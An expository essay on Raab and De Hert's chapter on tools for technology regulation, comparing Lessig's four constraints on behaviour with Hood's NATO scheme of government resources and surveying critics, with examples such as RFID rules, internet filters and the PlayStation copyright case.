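# Charles Raab and Paul De Hert on tools for technology regulation beyond Lessig and Hood

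## The chapter and the question it asks

*Tools for Technology Regulation* (2008), a book chapter by the political scientist Charles Raab and the lawyer Paul De Hert, is about the means by which people regulate technology and how best to analyse them. Raab and De Hert start from two well-known lists. The American law professor Lawrence Lessig distinguished four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, the market, and architecture, meaning the built or programmed features of a setting. The British political scientist Christopher Hood found four resources behind the tools of government: its central place in information networks, its legal power, its money, and its own staff and equipment. Raab and De Hert use Hood's work to break down Lessig's list, and reappraise Hood in the process. They want an approach that treats a statute, a code of practice or a piece of software as a working part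 of a regulatory regime, the set of instruments, actors and relations that together regulate a field.

This account of Raab and De Hert's argument relies on the chapter's title and three short descriptions by people close to the work, including Raab. The Australian judge Michael Kirby (2008), in *The Fundamental Problem of Regulating Technology*, summed up the conference where Raab and De Hert presented their paper, and wrote that they had "unpacked" Lessig's taxonomy with help from Hood's writings. The Dutch scholar of law and technology Bert-Jaap Koops (2010), in *Ten dimensions of technology regulation*, called the chapter a "reappraisal of Hood". Raab and Koops (2009), in *Privacy Actors, Performances and the Future of Privacy Protection*, cited it when they wrote that scholars need to know more about regulatory instruments "as an ensemble". Kirby thus described an examination of Lessig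 that drew on Hood, while Koops described an examination of Hood himself. The subtitle, *Seeking Analytical Approaches Beyond Lessig and Hood*, fits both readings, and "seeking" suggests that Raab and De Hert were looking for an approach more than presenting a finished one.

### The book and the conference

The chapter is on pages 263 to 285 of *Regulating Technologies*, a collection of seventeen chapters edited by Roger Brownsword and Karen Yeung and published by Hart Publishing in October 2008. Both editors were professors of law at King's College London, and the collection grew out of a conference there over the Easter weekend of April 2007. The conference launched TELOS, a research centre for the study of technology, ethics and law in society, and Lessig gave the keynote. He was the obvious starting point for the contributors, and a reviewer on the website bioethics.ac.uk in 2010 found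 substantial references to his work throughout the collection. Hood was a less obvious choice because he had written about government in general.

Kirby left the conference convinced that nobody, in any country, was really an expert on regulating technology. He wrote that it was easy to find a specialist in the intellectual property side of biotechnology, but much harder to find someone skilled in working out what new law, if any, a given technology needs and how to devise it. A good classification of instruments might help to fill roughly that gap.

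Brownsword and Yeung split their collection into two parts. Part One is about technology as a regulatory tool, such as the ticket barriers a transport company installs so that people cannot board without paying. In Yeung's example, retold by Kirby, a passenger in a hurry could still jump the barrier in the London Underground, in full view of everyone, while some Paris Metro stations had put in metal barriers that nobody could jump. The chapters in this part cover crime control technologies, internet filters and regulation by design. Part Two is about technology as a regulatory target, as when a legislature restricts research on human embryos. It has chapters on cloning, brain imaging, nanotechnology and Chinese renewable energy, and it includes Raab and De Hert's chapter, which is chapter 12 of the book.

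A chapter with "tools" in its title looks misplaced there, probably because the word has two uses. In the heading of Part One, a tool is a technology for regulating people. Raab and De Hert's title uses the word for any means of regulating technology, including many that are not technologies, such as statutes, codes of practice and taxes.

The two halves overlap, as a lawsuit that Kirby recounted shows. Sony had built a "technological protection measure" into its PlayStation games. In *Stevens v Sony*, which reached the High Court of Australia in 2005, Sony argued that the Australian Copyright Act protected this measure and that Stevens had unlawfully tried to get round it. The court, with Kirby on the bench, read the statute strictly and held that it did not cover Sony's device. Australia then changed the law, under pressure from the United States government and a free trade agreement between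 the two countries. Sony's measure was a tool because it regulated what players could do with a console they had bought. It was also a target because legislators and judges decided what legal protection it would have. Someone who studied only the software or only the Copyright Act would miss much of how the regulation worked, as well as the influence of the trade agreement.

### The authors and their working paper

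Raab came to the subject from the study of public policy. He had worked on privacy at the University of Edinburgh. With Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, he had written *The Governance of Privacy* (2003, second edition 2006), a survey of the instruments that countries around the world use to protect personal data. In *Revisiting The Governance of Privacy*, Bennett and Raab (2018) described how their approach differs from that of legal scholars. Students of public policy begin by asking how society governs some area of life and how policy makers design and choose their instruments, and they treat the content of the law as only part of the answer.

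De Hert, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, works on human rights, criminal law and data protection. At the 2007 conference he also spoke about the place of lawyers in regulating technology, and Kirby noted some of his aphorisms, including "law is merely what lawyers do". That talk drew on work with Serge Gutwirth and Laurent De Sutter, and the three contributed a separate chapter to the same collection.

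In 2007 Raab and De Hert also published a working paper, "The Regulation of Technology: Policy Tools and Policy Actors", in Tilburg University's legal studies series (number 004/2007). A policy actor is a person or body that shapes, uses, resists or has to live under a regulatory instrument. The title of the 2008 chapter names Lessig and Hood instead of policy actors, but Raab continued to write about these actors. His 2009 paper with Koops is almost entirely about the actors involved in privacy protection, from legislatures and courts to journalists and technology developers.

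### Regulation and its instruments

In its narrow sense, regulation means rules that a state makes and backs with sanctions. Koops defines it much more broadly as "the intentional influencing of someone's or something's behaviour". The broad sense applies here, if only because three of Lessig's four constraints are not state rules and the narrow sense would exclude them.

Koops's broad definition excludes influence that nobody intended. A flight of steps keeps wheelchair users out of a building whatever the architect had in mind, but under this definition the steps regulate only if somebody meant them to have that effect. The word "influencing" covers persuasion and price as well as command. The definition does not mention the state, so a trade association can regulate its members and a console maker its customers. The word "something's" allows for the direct regulation of machines, as when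 a manufacturer fits a lorry engine with a device that caps its speed.

In *The trouble with technology regulation from a legal perspective*, Gutwirth, De Hert and De Sutter object that regulation is too general a concept to capture what is specific about legal practice. They argue that treating law as just one more modality (Lessig's word for a kind of constraint) obscures what lawyers do when they make law, especially in the lower courts. Yet in his chapter with Raab in the same book, De Hert works with lists that include law as one constraint among others. This is a tension more than a contradiction, since one can use a broad word for everything that influences behaviour and still doubt that it explains how a judge decides a case. But listing "law" as one category in a classification does not by itself explain much about law.

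A regulatory instrument, or tool, is a means somebody uses to regulate. For the protection of personal data, Raab and Koops list laws, directives, codes of practice, privacy statements and seals, privacy-enhancing technologies (products designed to limit what a system reveals about people), contracts, binding corporate rules, and international agreements and treaties. These tools are very different. Courts enforce some, companies simply announce others to their customers, and the technologies work without anybody's consent or even knowledge.

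Something becomes an instrument when it is used as one. An encryption program is only a product until, for example, a data protection authority orders hospitals to install it. The order and the program are then both instruments, and the program's reach depends on the order. The line between instruments and actors is not always clear either. Bennett and Raab list "a country's commissioner" alongside laws, contracts and opt-out buttons, although a privacy commissioner also uses instruments.

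### What a classification is for

Whether Lessig's list or Hood's is good enough depends on what one wants to do with it. People may use a classification of instruments to describe a regime, to compare regimes, or to help choose an instrument, and a list can be good for one of these purposes and bad for another. This division is a reconstruction, not Raab and De Hert's own, but it has some basis in other work Raab co-wrote. Bennett and Raab write that the literature on policy instruments raises "empirical, comparative and normative questions", and Raab and Koops, in the passage where they cite the 2008 chapter, call for an understanding of regimes "both descriptively and in terms of possible improvements in regulatory design".

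A classification used to describe a regime needs a place for every instrument, and two people using it should put the same instrument in the same place. A privacy seal, for example, is a badge that a company displays to show that it meets some standard for handling data. In Lessig's terms, it could belong under the market because it attracts customers, under social norms because it appeals to a shared idea of decent conduct, or under law if a contract backs it. If all three answers are defensible, Lessig's list is useful for showing that the seal works in several ways at once, but it doesn't give the seal a single place.

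Comparison requires categories that stay fixed while their contents vary. In *The Governance of Privacy*, Bennett and Raab sorted instruments into transnational, regulatory, self-regulatory and technical ones. When they returned to the subject in 2018, they deliberately kept this typology to compare the two periods. They found that the types of instrument had stayed "remarkably stable" through fifteen years of upheaval in information technology, but countries now used them on a global scale and no longer in association with particular legal or administrative traditions. The reasons people gave for the instruments had also changed, with more weight on accountability, risk and ethics, though the typology alone could not have shown this because it does not classify reasons.

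Helping somebody choose is the hardest of the jobs, because the person needs to know how instruments differ in ways that matter to the choice. Internet filters, which came up repeatedly at the 2007 conference, show the difficulty. Kirby had found that a filter at the High Court of Australia blocked the Archbishop of Canterbury's website, presumably because one of the archbishop's addresses, the one Kirby was looking for, dealt with homosexuality. As a judge of the court, he could order his staff to override the filter, which most people cannot do. He also reported a talk by the legal scholar T. J. McIntyre, who described how a gay website in Saudi Arabia had been unblocked because the Saudi government provided an appeal procedure, with criteria for deciding appeals. Filters in Britain and elsewhere in Europe had nothing equivalent. On Lessig's list, the Saudi and British filters are both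 architecture, which is an accurate description but omits the appeal procedure, the difference that an official deciding what kind of filter to install would most need to know about.

A finer classification that included the right of appeal would help that official but would not settle which instrument to choose. Bennett and Raab point out that policy makers do not simply pick the best instrument available anywhere, because some instruments fit poorly with a country's constitution, administrative traditions or political culture. These constraints, which are often informal, affect which instruments policy makers can realistically choose.

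## Lessig's four constraints on behaviour

In *Code v2*, Lessig (2006) looks at regulation from the position of the person being regulated, whom he draws as a "pathetic dot" surrounded by four ovals: law, social norms, the market and architecture. Each constrains the dot in a different way, and the dot's regulation is the sum of the four. His example is smoking in America. The law keeps smokers from lighting up on aeroplanes and in lifts, but otherwise seldom affects them. Social norms constrain them more, since smokers know that they should ask before lighting a cigarette in a shared car but needn't at a picnic. The price of cigarettes is a market constraint. The cigarette's design is an architectural constraint, because nicotine makes it addictive and a strong smell reduces the number of places where people can smoke it.

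Lessig (1998), in *The New Chicago School*, presented the scheme as a way to combine economic accounts of behaviour with accounts based on norms. In 1999 he applied it to the internet in the first edition of *Code* and in an article, *The Law of the Horse*. The article's title comes from the judge Frank Easterbrook, who had told a conference in Chicago that there was no more a law of cyberspace than a "law of the horse", and that lawyers would do better to study general rules. Lessig (1999) replied in the article that cyberspace was worth their attention because it shows how much regulation in general depends on the design of the place where people act.

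### How each one constrains

In an appendix to *Code v2*, Lessig separated the four by who applies them and when they take effect.

| Modality | How it constrains | Who applies it | When it bites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Threat of punishment | The state, through police, prosecutors and courts | After the act |
| Social norms | Stigma, from criticism to ostracism | Members of a community | After the act |
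| Market | Price | Buyers and sellers, under rules of property and contract | At the moment of exchange |
| Architecture | Physical or technical burden | Nobody, once it is in place | During the attempt |

Law and norms differ from architecture in when they take effect. Someone who breaks into a neighbour's empty house may face a trespass charge and the neighbours' disapproval later, but the lock is in the way from the start. This difference can disappear in practice, because most people have absorbed the law and the norm and feel them before they act. Lessig thinks that law and norms need at least a little of this absorption, since nobody can obey a rule they have never heard of. Architecture doesn't need it, because a lock stops even a thief who doesn't know it is a lock.

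Architecture also does not depend on anyone's willingness to enforce it. Lessig gives the example of crews in American missile silos. In tests, the army found that it could rely on them less and less to launch on command. Wiring every missile to a button on the president's desk would solve that problem but remove a human check that may be worth having.

Lessig distinguishes norms from habits. Most people may drive to work between seven and eight, but it is not rude to leave at ten. He defines architecture very widely, including natural limits such as the speed of light. This goes beyond Koops's definition of regulation as intentional influence, because nobody set those limits to influence behaviour.

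### Indirect regulation and the best mix

A government that wants more drivers to wear seatbelts can order them to. Lessig calls this direct regulation. The government can also pay for a campaign that stigmatises driving without one, subsidise insurers who offer belt-wearers lower rates, or make manufacturers fit a system that keeps the engine off until the driver buckles up. These are all indirect regulation, because the government uses law to change norms, the market or architecture, which then influence the driver.

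Each method has some effect and some drawbacks, so Lessig framed the regulator's question as "Which mix is optimal?" His answer depends on what he calls plasticity, or how easily a regulator can change each constraint in a given setting. Norms may work best in a small, close community. Buildings were hard to change in tenth-century Europe, but a modern office manager can install transparent cubicles to watch staff. He expected regulating code to be the most effective method online.

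Lessig leaves the regulator to decide what is "optimal" by weighing efficiency against values such as humaneness. Life imprisonment for stealing car radios might stop the thefts, and so might a security code that makes a radio useless in any other car. The code probably costs less and is more humane. A life sentence for illegal parking could be very efficient, because almost nobody would risk it, but it would be barbaric. He also warns that the constraints can work against each other, citing Tracey Meares's argument that extreme drug sentences weaken the communities whose disapproval would otherwise keep drug use down.

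### What the scheme brings to light

In the 1990s many people believed that governments could not control behaviour online, because users were anonymous and might be in any country. Lessig's scheme is most persuasive against this view. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, but a website in 1999 could not, so age limits that worked in shops failed online. The US Congress had passed two statutes to keep pornography from children, and the courts had blocked both, at least in part. Lessig proposed a different statute. Browser makers would have to add a "kids mode" that told websites the user was a minor, and websites would then have to block harmful material and collect no identifying data. Enforcement would be easy because two companies made about 90 per cent of browsers. The statute would change what children could reach without giving them any orders. Although it was only a proposal,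 its feasibility is enough to refute the idea that the internet is by nature beyond regulation.

The scheme also helps explain how a state can hide a policy inside a design. Until 1948, American property deeds could forbid sale to people of a particular race, and by one estimate such clauses covered a quarter of the properties in south Chicago. After the Supreme Court ruled against them, Lessig writes, local governments kept neighbourhoods apart with zoning, railway tracks and highways that had no easy crossings. Residents then appeared to be living apart by choice, whereas the purpose of the old clauses had been open. Lessig objects when a government avoids responsibility for a policy by building it into something people take for a fact of life. He does not object to indirect regulation as such, and points out that nobody is fooled about the origin of a speed bump.

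Software makes this easier because most people cannot inspect it. Carnivore, an FBI system from the late 1990s, was supposed to pick out only the emails of a suspect named in a court order. The vendor could keep the code secret, so the public had to rely on the government's assurance that it did.

One reader, the president of an internet business, complained that Lessig used "regulation" for both companies and governments, although only governments have guns and badges. Lessig replied that the reader had himself described companies trying to control their customers. That is a fair defence of using the word broadly, but it doesn't answer the point about force, since a customer can usually leave a company more easily than a citizen can leave a state.

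### A test on radio tags

A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag is a small chip with an antenna, which a reader can identify by radio without a clear line of sight. In February 2008 the European Commission issued a draft recommendation on privacy and security for these tags. In *Modality Mix of RFID Regulation*, Ronzani (2008) analysed each article of the draft using Lessig's four constraints. Ronzani, who was at Copenhagen Business School and IBM Research but wrote in a personal capacity, concluded that the Commission should drop the draft because existing law already covered most of it and the rest could be left largely to the other three constraints, above all norms. By contrast, two-thirds of the 2,190 people and organisations that responded to a Commission consultation in 2006 thought existing legislation inadequate, and only 15 per cent thought self-regulation was enough by itself.

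The main law was the 1995 data protection directive, which applied to personal data whatever device collected them. Norms included the guidelines of EPCglobal, the industry's standards body. In the market, the general assumption was that simple tags would not spread widely until they cost less than one cent. Architecture covered the physics of radio waves, which water absorbs and metal reflects, as well as the computer systems behind the tags. Ronzani emphasises those systems. A tag in a shop usually holds only a product code, so a snooper would need the shop's database to connect it to a customer.

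Under Article 7 of the draft, a shop would have to switch off the tag at the point of sale if the system processed personal data or was likely to generate them, unless the customer asked to keep the tag working. Ronzani distinguishes switching off the tag, which is architecture because nobody can read a dead tag, from the requirement to do so, which is law if a legislature imposes it. He would prefer an industry guideline, which is a norm. He expects customers to enforce it by boycotting shops that break it, and a boycott works partly through the market.

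This overlap is not necessarily a mistake in Lessig's scheme. A law on switching off tags threatens the shopkeeper with punishment, and the switched-off tag then prevents anyone with a reader from scanning it. Law constrains one of Lessig's "dots", the shopkeeper, and architecture constrains another, the person with the reader, so one has to specify whose behaviour one means before classifying the measure.

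The headings are less useful for choosing between a law and a guideline. In discussing privacy risk assessments, Ronzani accepts that guidelines are likely to be inadequate for privacy, yet he relies on one for switching off tags. The boycott is also doubtful, because customers can punish a shop only if they know that its tags still work, and Ronzani himself reports the concern that people may not know they are carrying one. The draft recommendation is hard to classify too. Ronzani counts it as law because a central authority issued it, but it bound nobody, and Lessig's definition of law depends on the threat of punishment.

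Difficulties like these may be why Raab and de Hert "unpacked" the taxonomy, as Kirby puts it. The word suggests the direction of their criticism but not the steps, so what follows is a reconstruction. Someone choosing an instrument needs to know what it demands of the government, but Lessig sorts constraints by what the regulated person faces. He therefore treats a tax, a subsidy and an advertising campaign all as law working indirectly, although the tax raises money, the subsidy spends it and the campaign depends on people listening. Hood's list of government resources would separate them.

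Lessig could answer that he wanted to describe the constraints a person faces. A smoker who pays a dollar more faces the same constraint whether the dollar goes to the treasury or to the tobacco company, and a list of government resources would not show that. This is a good defence of his list as a description, but a ministry choosing among instruments would still need a list of those resources as well.

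### Law as a practice with its own aims

Gutwirth and colleagues go further and reject the idea of an optimal mix. According to the bioethics.ac.uk review of *Regulating Technologies*, they object to treating regulation as something that comes from outside with its goal already fixed, and the four modalities as tools for reaching that goal. On that view, if the regulator misses the goal, the fault must lie in the tools and never in the regulation. They argue that law, science and politics are practices, each with its own aims and conditions of success. They take their account of a practice from the philosopher Isabelle Stengers and of legal practice from Bruno Latour. On this account, a judge has to satisfy the standards of legal reasoning, whether or not the result suits anyone's plan. A regulator can therefore propose a rule to lawyers but cannot dictate what they will do with it.

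The High Court of Australia's ruling in the PlayStation case fits Raab and De Hert's argument, but the court's independence only delayed what Sony wanted, because Australia then changed its law.

Gutwirth and colleagues would rather ask lawyers how they deal with new technologies than design a programme for them to carry out. The reviewer of *Regulating Technologies* notes that this may mean leaving a technology alone until it causes problems. Gutwirth and colleagues accept that risk because they think fear solves nothing. Lessig's idea of plasticity helps to explain the drawback of waiting, which is that a design is usually harder to change once millions of people depend on it.

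Lessig had already conceded that law does more than threaten punishment. In a note to *The Law of the Horse*, he wrote that he was describing only one part of law and not its essence. *Code v2* adds that law also expresses a community's values, sets up the institutions of government and gives people rights against them. It also includes *New York v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a provision that pushed states to pass the nuclear waste laws Congress wanted. These concessions help defend the list of four constraints, because a threat of punishment is still a constraint even if law does other things too. They do less to defend the idea of an optimal mix, because a regulator cannot work out the best combination of constraints in advance if the courts will interpret the law by their own standards.

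### People who respond

Andrew Murray's chapter in the same collection is about the regulated people, whom Lessig drew as dots. In *Nodes and gravity in virtual space*, Murray (2011) credits Lessig and others with showing the weaknesses of John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration that cyberspace was immune to governments. But in the 2008 chapter, according to the reviewer of *Regulating Technologies*, he argues that people online are "active regulatees" who respond to regulation and take part in it, along with the state and many others. Their responses change the environment, so a rigid intervention soon stops fitting it, as Murray illustrates with copyright and file sharing. He therefore wants regulators to work in a closed loop, an idea he takes from Forrester, observing what each intervention does and adjusting the next one.

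Thibault Schrepel makes a similar argument using Lessig's example of smoking in *The Not-So-Pathetic Dot Theory* (Network Law Review, 2022). Smokers can buy cigarettes in a cheaper state, lobby for different laws and change what other people find acceptable. They can also favour one type of cigarette, which gives manufacturers a reason to make more of it. Similarly, some companies left for New Jersey when New York introduced a licence for Bitcoin businesses. Schrepel concludes that regulators should collect data on how people adapt, then revise their rules, instead of trying to write permanent ones.

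Lessig's diagram leaves these influences out, but he said at the time that a complete account would include them and that he was concentrating on deliberate government intervention. He also has a better reply, which is that people can respond only to constraints they notice. In 1999 a web user could hardly object to invisible tracking. Murray's argument is convincing for file sharers, who knew what the record companies were trying to stop, but it is less convincing for hidden code, which worried Lessig most.

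### Regulation by code in current legal theory

Legal theorists still start from Lessig, but they now argue about whether architecture belongs on the same list as law. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, trace this debate through Roger Brownsword, Mireille Hildebrandt and William Lucy. One of Brownsword's examples is a golf cart with satellite positioning that cannot leave its permitted path. A sign telling drivers to stay on the path would be a norm in the broad sense, something they ought to follow but could ignore. Brownsword thinks the cart's controls are no longer normative, because they determine only what drivers can and can't do. Hildebrandt prefers to call them a technological kind of normativity.

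Lucy draws the most dramatic conclusion, the "death of law". In Lucy's account, modern law treats people as identical abstract beings, holds them to the same general standards and allows them only a few excuses. Control by technology has none of these features, and Lucy expects it to displace traditional law.

Ződi and Bódig think this exaggerates the novelty. They agree with Brownsword that guidance is normative only while people can still disobey it, which puts Lessig's locked door and his threat of jail in different categories. But they expect law and code to keep working together in a changing balance, and they look for the important developments in places such as the "private legal systems" of internet platforms. The distinction does not refute Lessig, who had himself noted that law, norms and the market depend on somebody's judgment while architecture does not. He grouped the four because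 they all affect what people do, and the grouping still works for that purpose.

Lessig's term "modalities" is also used in teaching. The ninth chapter of *Regulating the new* (Leenes 2026), a textbook from Tilburg University, is titled "More than law: modalities and instruments of regulation". Earlier chapters cover how to define the problem, the limits of existing law and what justifies regulating. Students also play a card game in which teams of five act as the European Commission and put together a set of interventions for a new technology.

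## Hood's four resources of government

In *The Tools of Government* (1983), Hood took the regulator's point of view and asked what a government can use to find something out or change what people do. His answer owed a lot to engineering. According to a memorial text from All Souls College, Oxford (2025), Hood drew on the engineering background of Andrew Dunsire, an early influence, and thought in terms of the basic parts of a control system: directors, detectors and effectors. In a heating system, the thermometer is a detector, the boiler is an effector, and the thermostat is the director, which controls when the boiler switches on.

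Hood's tools are the detectors and effectors of government, and he left out most of the directing. He and his former student Helen Margetts revised the book for a world with the internet in *The Tools of Government in the Digital Age* (Hood and Margetts, 2007), adding more on how governments get information and how their tools have changed. They deliberately ignored most of what goes on inside government and concentrated on the point where it meets individuals.

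### Four resources and eight cells

Margetts defined the four resources in a lecture, according to notes published on the blog ICTlogy (2007). Nodality means being at the centre of social and information networks. Authority is the legal or official power to demand, forbid, guarantee or adjudicate. Treasure is a stock of money or other things the government can exchange. Organisation is a stock of people, land, buildings, materials and equipment, arranged so that the government can act directly. The initials spell NATO, and scholars often call the list the NATO scheme.

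Government can use each of the four resources to gather information or to influence behaviour, so the classification has eight cells. A body at the centre of a network receives news from people, who also hear its announcements. Legal power can force a company to answer questions or to stop doing something. Money can buy information or cooperation, and staff with the right equipment can watch or intervene.

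A data protection authority, the public body that supervises how organisations handle personal data, can illustrate all eight. The example is invented and does not come from Hood or from Raab and De Hert.

| Resource | As detector | As effector |
|---|---|---|
| Nodality | People send in complaints | The authority publishes guidance and names companies that break the rules |
| Authority | It orders a company to hand over records | It issues an enforcement notice or a fine |
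| Treasure | It pays a laboratory to test an app | It gives a grant to developers of privacy software |
| Organisation | Its technicians log the trackers on a website | Its programmers write a free tool that blocks trackers |

Hood and Margetts call the detectors nodal receivers, requisitions, rewards and ergonomic detectors. Rewards, the treasure detector, have little use here because the authority receives complaints free of charge and can demand records, so it seldom needs to pay for information. Treasure has little use as an effector too, since there is little sense in paying companies to obey a law that already binds them. A fine relies on the authority's legal power rather than its treasure, because the company loses money but the authority spends none.

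The authority's organisation effectors are limited for a different reason. The data sit on other people's computers, so its staff cannot simply delete them and have to order the company to do it. A fire brigade would fill this cell easily. An authority with this profile relies heavily on its legal powers and public statements, and it will struggle if a court narrows those powers or companies learn to ignore the statements.

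Some actions belong in two cells. An inspection, for example, needs both a legal right to enter the building and an inspector who understands the servers. Howlett, Giest and colleagues (2025), in *New policy tools and traditional policy models*, classify each tool under the resource it relies on most. This gives every tool one place, though two people could still disagree about which resource an inspection relies on most.

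### The case for the scheme

The NATO scheme is easy to remember, yet it aims to cover everything a government can do. Page and McLean (2025), in *Christopher Hood*, a memoir for the British Academy, attribute much of its lasting appeal to this clarity and simplicity. They also credit it with drawing attention to how laws, financial incentives and other instruments work across different areas of policy. Someone who goes through the eight cells before choosing a tool may notice an option they had forgotten.

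According to Page and McLean, Hood asked whether sorting tools was any more useful than "collecting stamps". He concluded that his scheme probably had limited practical use beyond making sense of complexity and perhaps getting policy makers to think a little more about what they were doing.

Hood's scheme is also useful for comparison. Depaoli, Sorrentino and De Marco (2021), in *Social and Ethical Shifts in the Digital Age*, explain that Hood and Margetts kept their definitions broad so they could compare governments with different political cultures, and the same government at different times. For the same reason, they wanted a "technology-free" method. A compulsory census is a detector based on authority whether people fill it in on paper or online, so one can ask how the change of technology affected its cost and accuracy. Hood and Margetts concluded that the four basic resources had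 survived the arrival of digital technology, and that detectors had changed more than effectors, partly because almost everyone now carried a mobile phone.

They also used the scheme to describe what better government might look like. Digital tools could be more precise, affecting only the intended people and only as much as necessary. A government that wanted to intrude as little as possible would prefer nodality and treasure to authority and organisation where it could.

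Hood's categories make it possible to compare the tools that different countries use, but few scholars have done so. Capano and Howlett (2019), in *The State of Policy Instrument Analysis*, called comparative research on policy instruments "quite undeveloped". They found many descriptions of particular fields, especially environmental policy, but little explanation of why countries choose different tools.

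### The two lists side by side

None of Lessig's four modes of regulation is equivalent to one of Hood's four resources, although law has something in common with authority, the market with treasure, norms with nodality and architecture with organisation.

Lessig's law and Hood's authority are the closest match. A ban uses the government's authority and threatens the people it binds with punishment. But Hood and Margetts also count permits and certificates as authority, and a certificate of good practice carries no threat of punishment. A subsidy fits the pairing of Lessig's market with Hood's treasure, since the government spends money and the buyer sees a lower price. A tobacco tax does not fit that pairing, because the government raises the price smokers pay by using its legal power and spends nothing.

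A campaign against drink-driving uses nodality to change a norm. A flood warning also uses nodality, but it works by giving people new information, without appealing to anyone's disapproval. Governments can also change norms without nodality, as when a ban on smoking in restaurants gradually makes it seem rude to smoke near people who are eating. A government uses organisation to produce architecture when its road crew builds a speed bump, but it uses authority to produce architecture when it makes car manufacturers fit the seatbelt system in Lessig's example. A nurse in a public clinic is an example of organisation that isn't architecture.

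Hood's four resources do not match Lessig's four constraints one to one, because Hood classifies tools by the resources a regulator uses, while Lessig classifies them by how they constrain the people being regulated. Half of Hood's scheme, the detectors that government uses to gather information, has no equivalent in Lessig's, because gathering information does not in itself constrain anyone. Carnivore, the FBI's email monitoring system, was a detector that combined authority, in the form of a court order, with organization, in the form of the FBI's own equipment.

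A regulator who uses both Lessig's and Hood's lists can see that the speed bump and the seatbelt system place the same kind of constraint on drivers, but that the speed bump requires a road crew while the seatbelt system requires a statute and manufacturers who comply with it. A ministry with a large budget and a weak parliament might reasonably choose differently from one with a small budget and a strong parliament.

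Koops mentions Raab and De Hert's reappraisal of Hood without summarising it, so their conclusions are hard to establish. His own treatment suggests what a reappraisal might add. He presents Lessig's list and Hood's as alternative versions of the regulatory toolbox and puts both on a single dimension of technology regulation, together with the regulators, the people they regulate and the institutions in which they all act. He groups these because each shapes the others. Hood's eight cells do not show such connections. In the data protection example, the complaints may lead to the order for records, which may lead to the enforcement notice, but the table would look the same if the three were unrelated.

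### Resources outside government

One objection to Hood is that he looks at regulation only from the government's side. This is a serious gap for technology regulation, because a company that runs an app store or a games console also regulates millions of people.

Hood and Margetts wrote about governments, but other actors can use the same resources. In her 2007 lecture, as ICTlogy recorded it, Margetts asked what any actor uses to get others to do what it wants, and listed information, reputation, money, legitimate authority and organisational capital. She also described competition for nodality online, where search engines act as gatekeepers. In experiments that tested how well government websites competed, 56 per cent of answers in an open search used information from government sources, but only a minority came from direct.gov.uk, the British government's main portal.

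Margetts and John (2024) take this further in *How rediscovering nodality can improve democratic governance in a digital world*, arguing that citizens' nodality has grown alongside the government's and that citizens can use it to challenge what the government tells them. They think such challenges can partly strengthen the government's own nodality. Margetts also worked on *Who is driving the conversation?* (Chakraborty, Castro-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), which analyses the nodality of British members of parliament and journalists on social media.

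This is a good reply for nodality, and it extends easily to treasure and organisation, since large technology companies have plenty of money and staff. It fits authority less well. A console maker can ban a player under its terms of service, but those terms depend on contract law and ultimately on the courts. One could call this borrowed authority, or say that the company relies instead on its control of the console. The extended scheme also still describes the regulator, so one would have to go back to Lessig to learn what constrains the banned player.

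### Whether choosing a tool is a technical matter

In *Understanding Public Policy through Its Instruments*, the French political scientists Lascoumes and Le Galès (2007) argue that every policy instrument carries values and an idea of how the state should relate to the people it governs. An instrument also has effects of its own, whatever its official aim, and favours some people's interests over others', so powerful groups have good reason to fight over which one a government adopts. Lascoumes and Le Galès object that much of the literature treats instruments as natural objects, ready for use, and considers only their effectiveness.

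One of Lascoumes and Le Galès's examples is a method French governments used from the 1960s to calculate the growth of civil service pay from the total wage bill. Philippe Bezès had traced how the method gradually became a way to hold down spending with hardly anyone noticing. In another example, crime statistics, Lascoumes and Le Galès write that figures on recorded delinquency had for about twenty years encouraged an explanation linking young people, violence and areas where immigrants lived. Police, judges and politicians accepted the explanation, and it became very hard to displace. In Hood's terms the statistics are a detector, and they affected what the government thought the problem was as well as providing information about it.

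Lascoumes and Le Galès base their list of five types of instrument partly on Hood's scheme, although they misreport his four resources as "modality, authority, pressure, institution". For each type, they add the political relationship it involves and what makes it legitimate. Laws and regulations, for example, involve a state that acts as a guardian and imposes a general interest through elected representatives.

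Hood's *Intellectual obsolescence and intellectual makeovers* (2007), published in the same issue of *Governance*, surveyed two decades of work on policy instruments. It was not a reply to Lascoumes and Le Galès, but it is relevant to their objection. Hood distinguished three approaches: treating types of institution as tools, studying the politics of how people select tools, and general classifications, like his own, that are meant to be independent of both institutions and technology. He argued that these approaches mostly address different questions and so do not compete. In their book, Hood and Margetts asked whether the contest between the three was "a phoney war".

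Hood is right that one can classify a tax without explaining who lobbied for it, and the classification may help someone study the lobbying. But classification is harder to separate from politics once it starts to guide choices. The preference for nodality and treasure over authority reflects a view of how governments should treat people, and a reasonable person could prefer an open command to a well-aimed message. Raab seems to have been closer to the French position. A year after the chapter appeared, he and Koops wrote that designing privacy instruments is "not a dispassionate technocratic process" but a political one with many conflicting interests.

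Depaoli and colleagues contrast Hood and Margetts with Hildebrandt, who argues that digital systems cannot be neutral tools because they steer people in ways that nobody may have intended or noticed. For instance, a system can predict what someone wants and act on the prediction before the person has consciously decided anything. Hood thought that changing technology made a technology-free classification more necessary, as a fixed basis for comparison. Such a classification does help in comparing a paper census with an online one. But anyone deciding whether to allow a predictive system needs to know how it works, and they can't learn that from its place in Hood's classification.

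### Nudges, digital tools and platforms

Governments now use instruments that hardly existed in 1983. Howlett and colleagues tested whether the NATO scheme could cover three groups of them: behavioural tools such as nudges, digital tools such as software that picks out likely tax evaders, and collaborative tools such as crowdsourcing. They concluded that most fit well. They combined Hood's four resources with a division between substantive and procedural tools, rather than his division between detectors and effectors. Substantive tools, such as subsidies, affect the goods and services people produce and use, while procedural tools, such as public hearings, affect how policy is made.

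Nudges are the least convincing fit. Howlett and colleagues treat them as mainly a matter of information, which works for a sign pointing people towards the stairs. It works less well for another of their examples, a service agreement that releases customers' personal data unless they opt out. That default also applies to customers who never read the agreement. If a law sets the default, the government has used authority, and the customer faces something closer to Lessig's architecture. Howlett and colleagues' own table lists nudges under information but "choice architecture", the design of the setting in which people choose, under another resource.

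The trouble with digital tools is that their effects can change a great deal while they stay in the same cell. An electricity company has always been able to cut off customers who don't pay. Howlett and colleagues point out that software can now do this automatically, and that an elderly couple might lose their heating in winter before anybody could correct a mistake. The slower manual process left time for corrections. As with the Saudi and British internet filters, the difference that matters most to the people affected is in the procedure around the tool.

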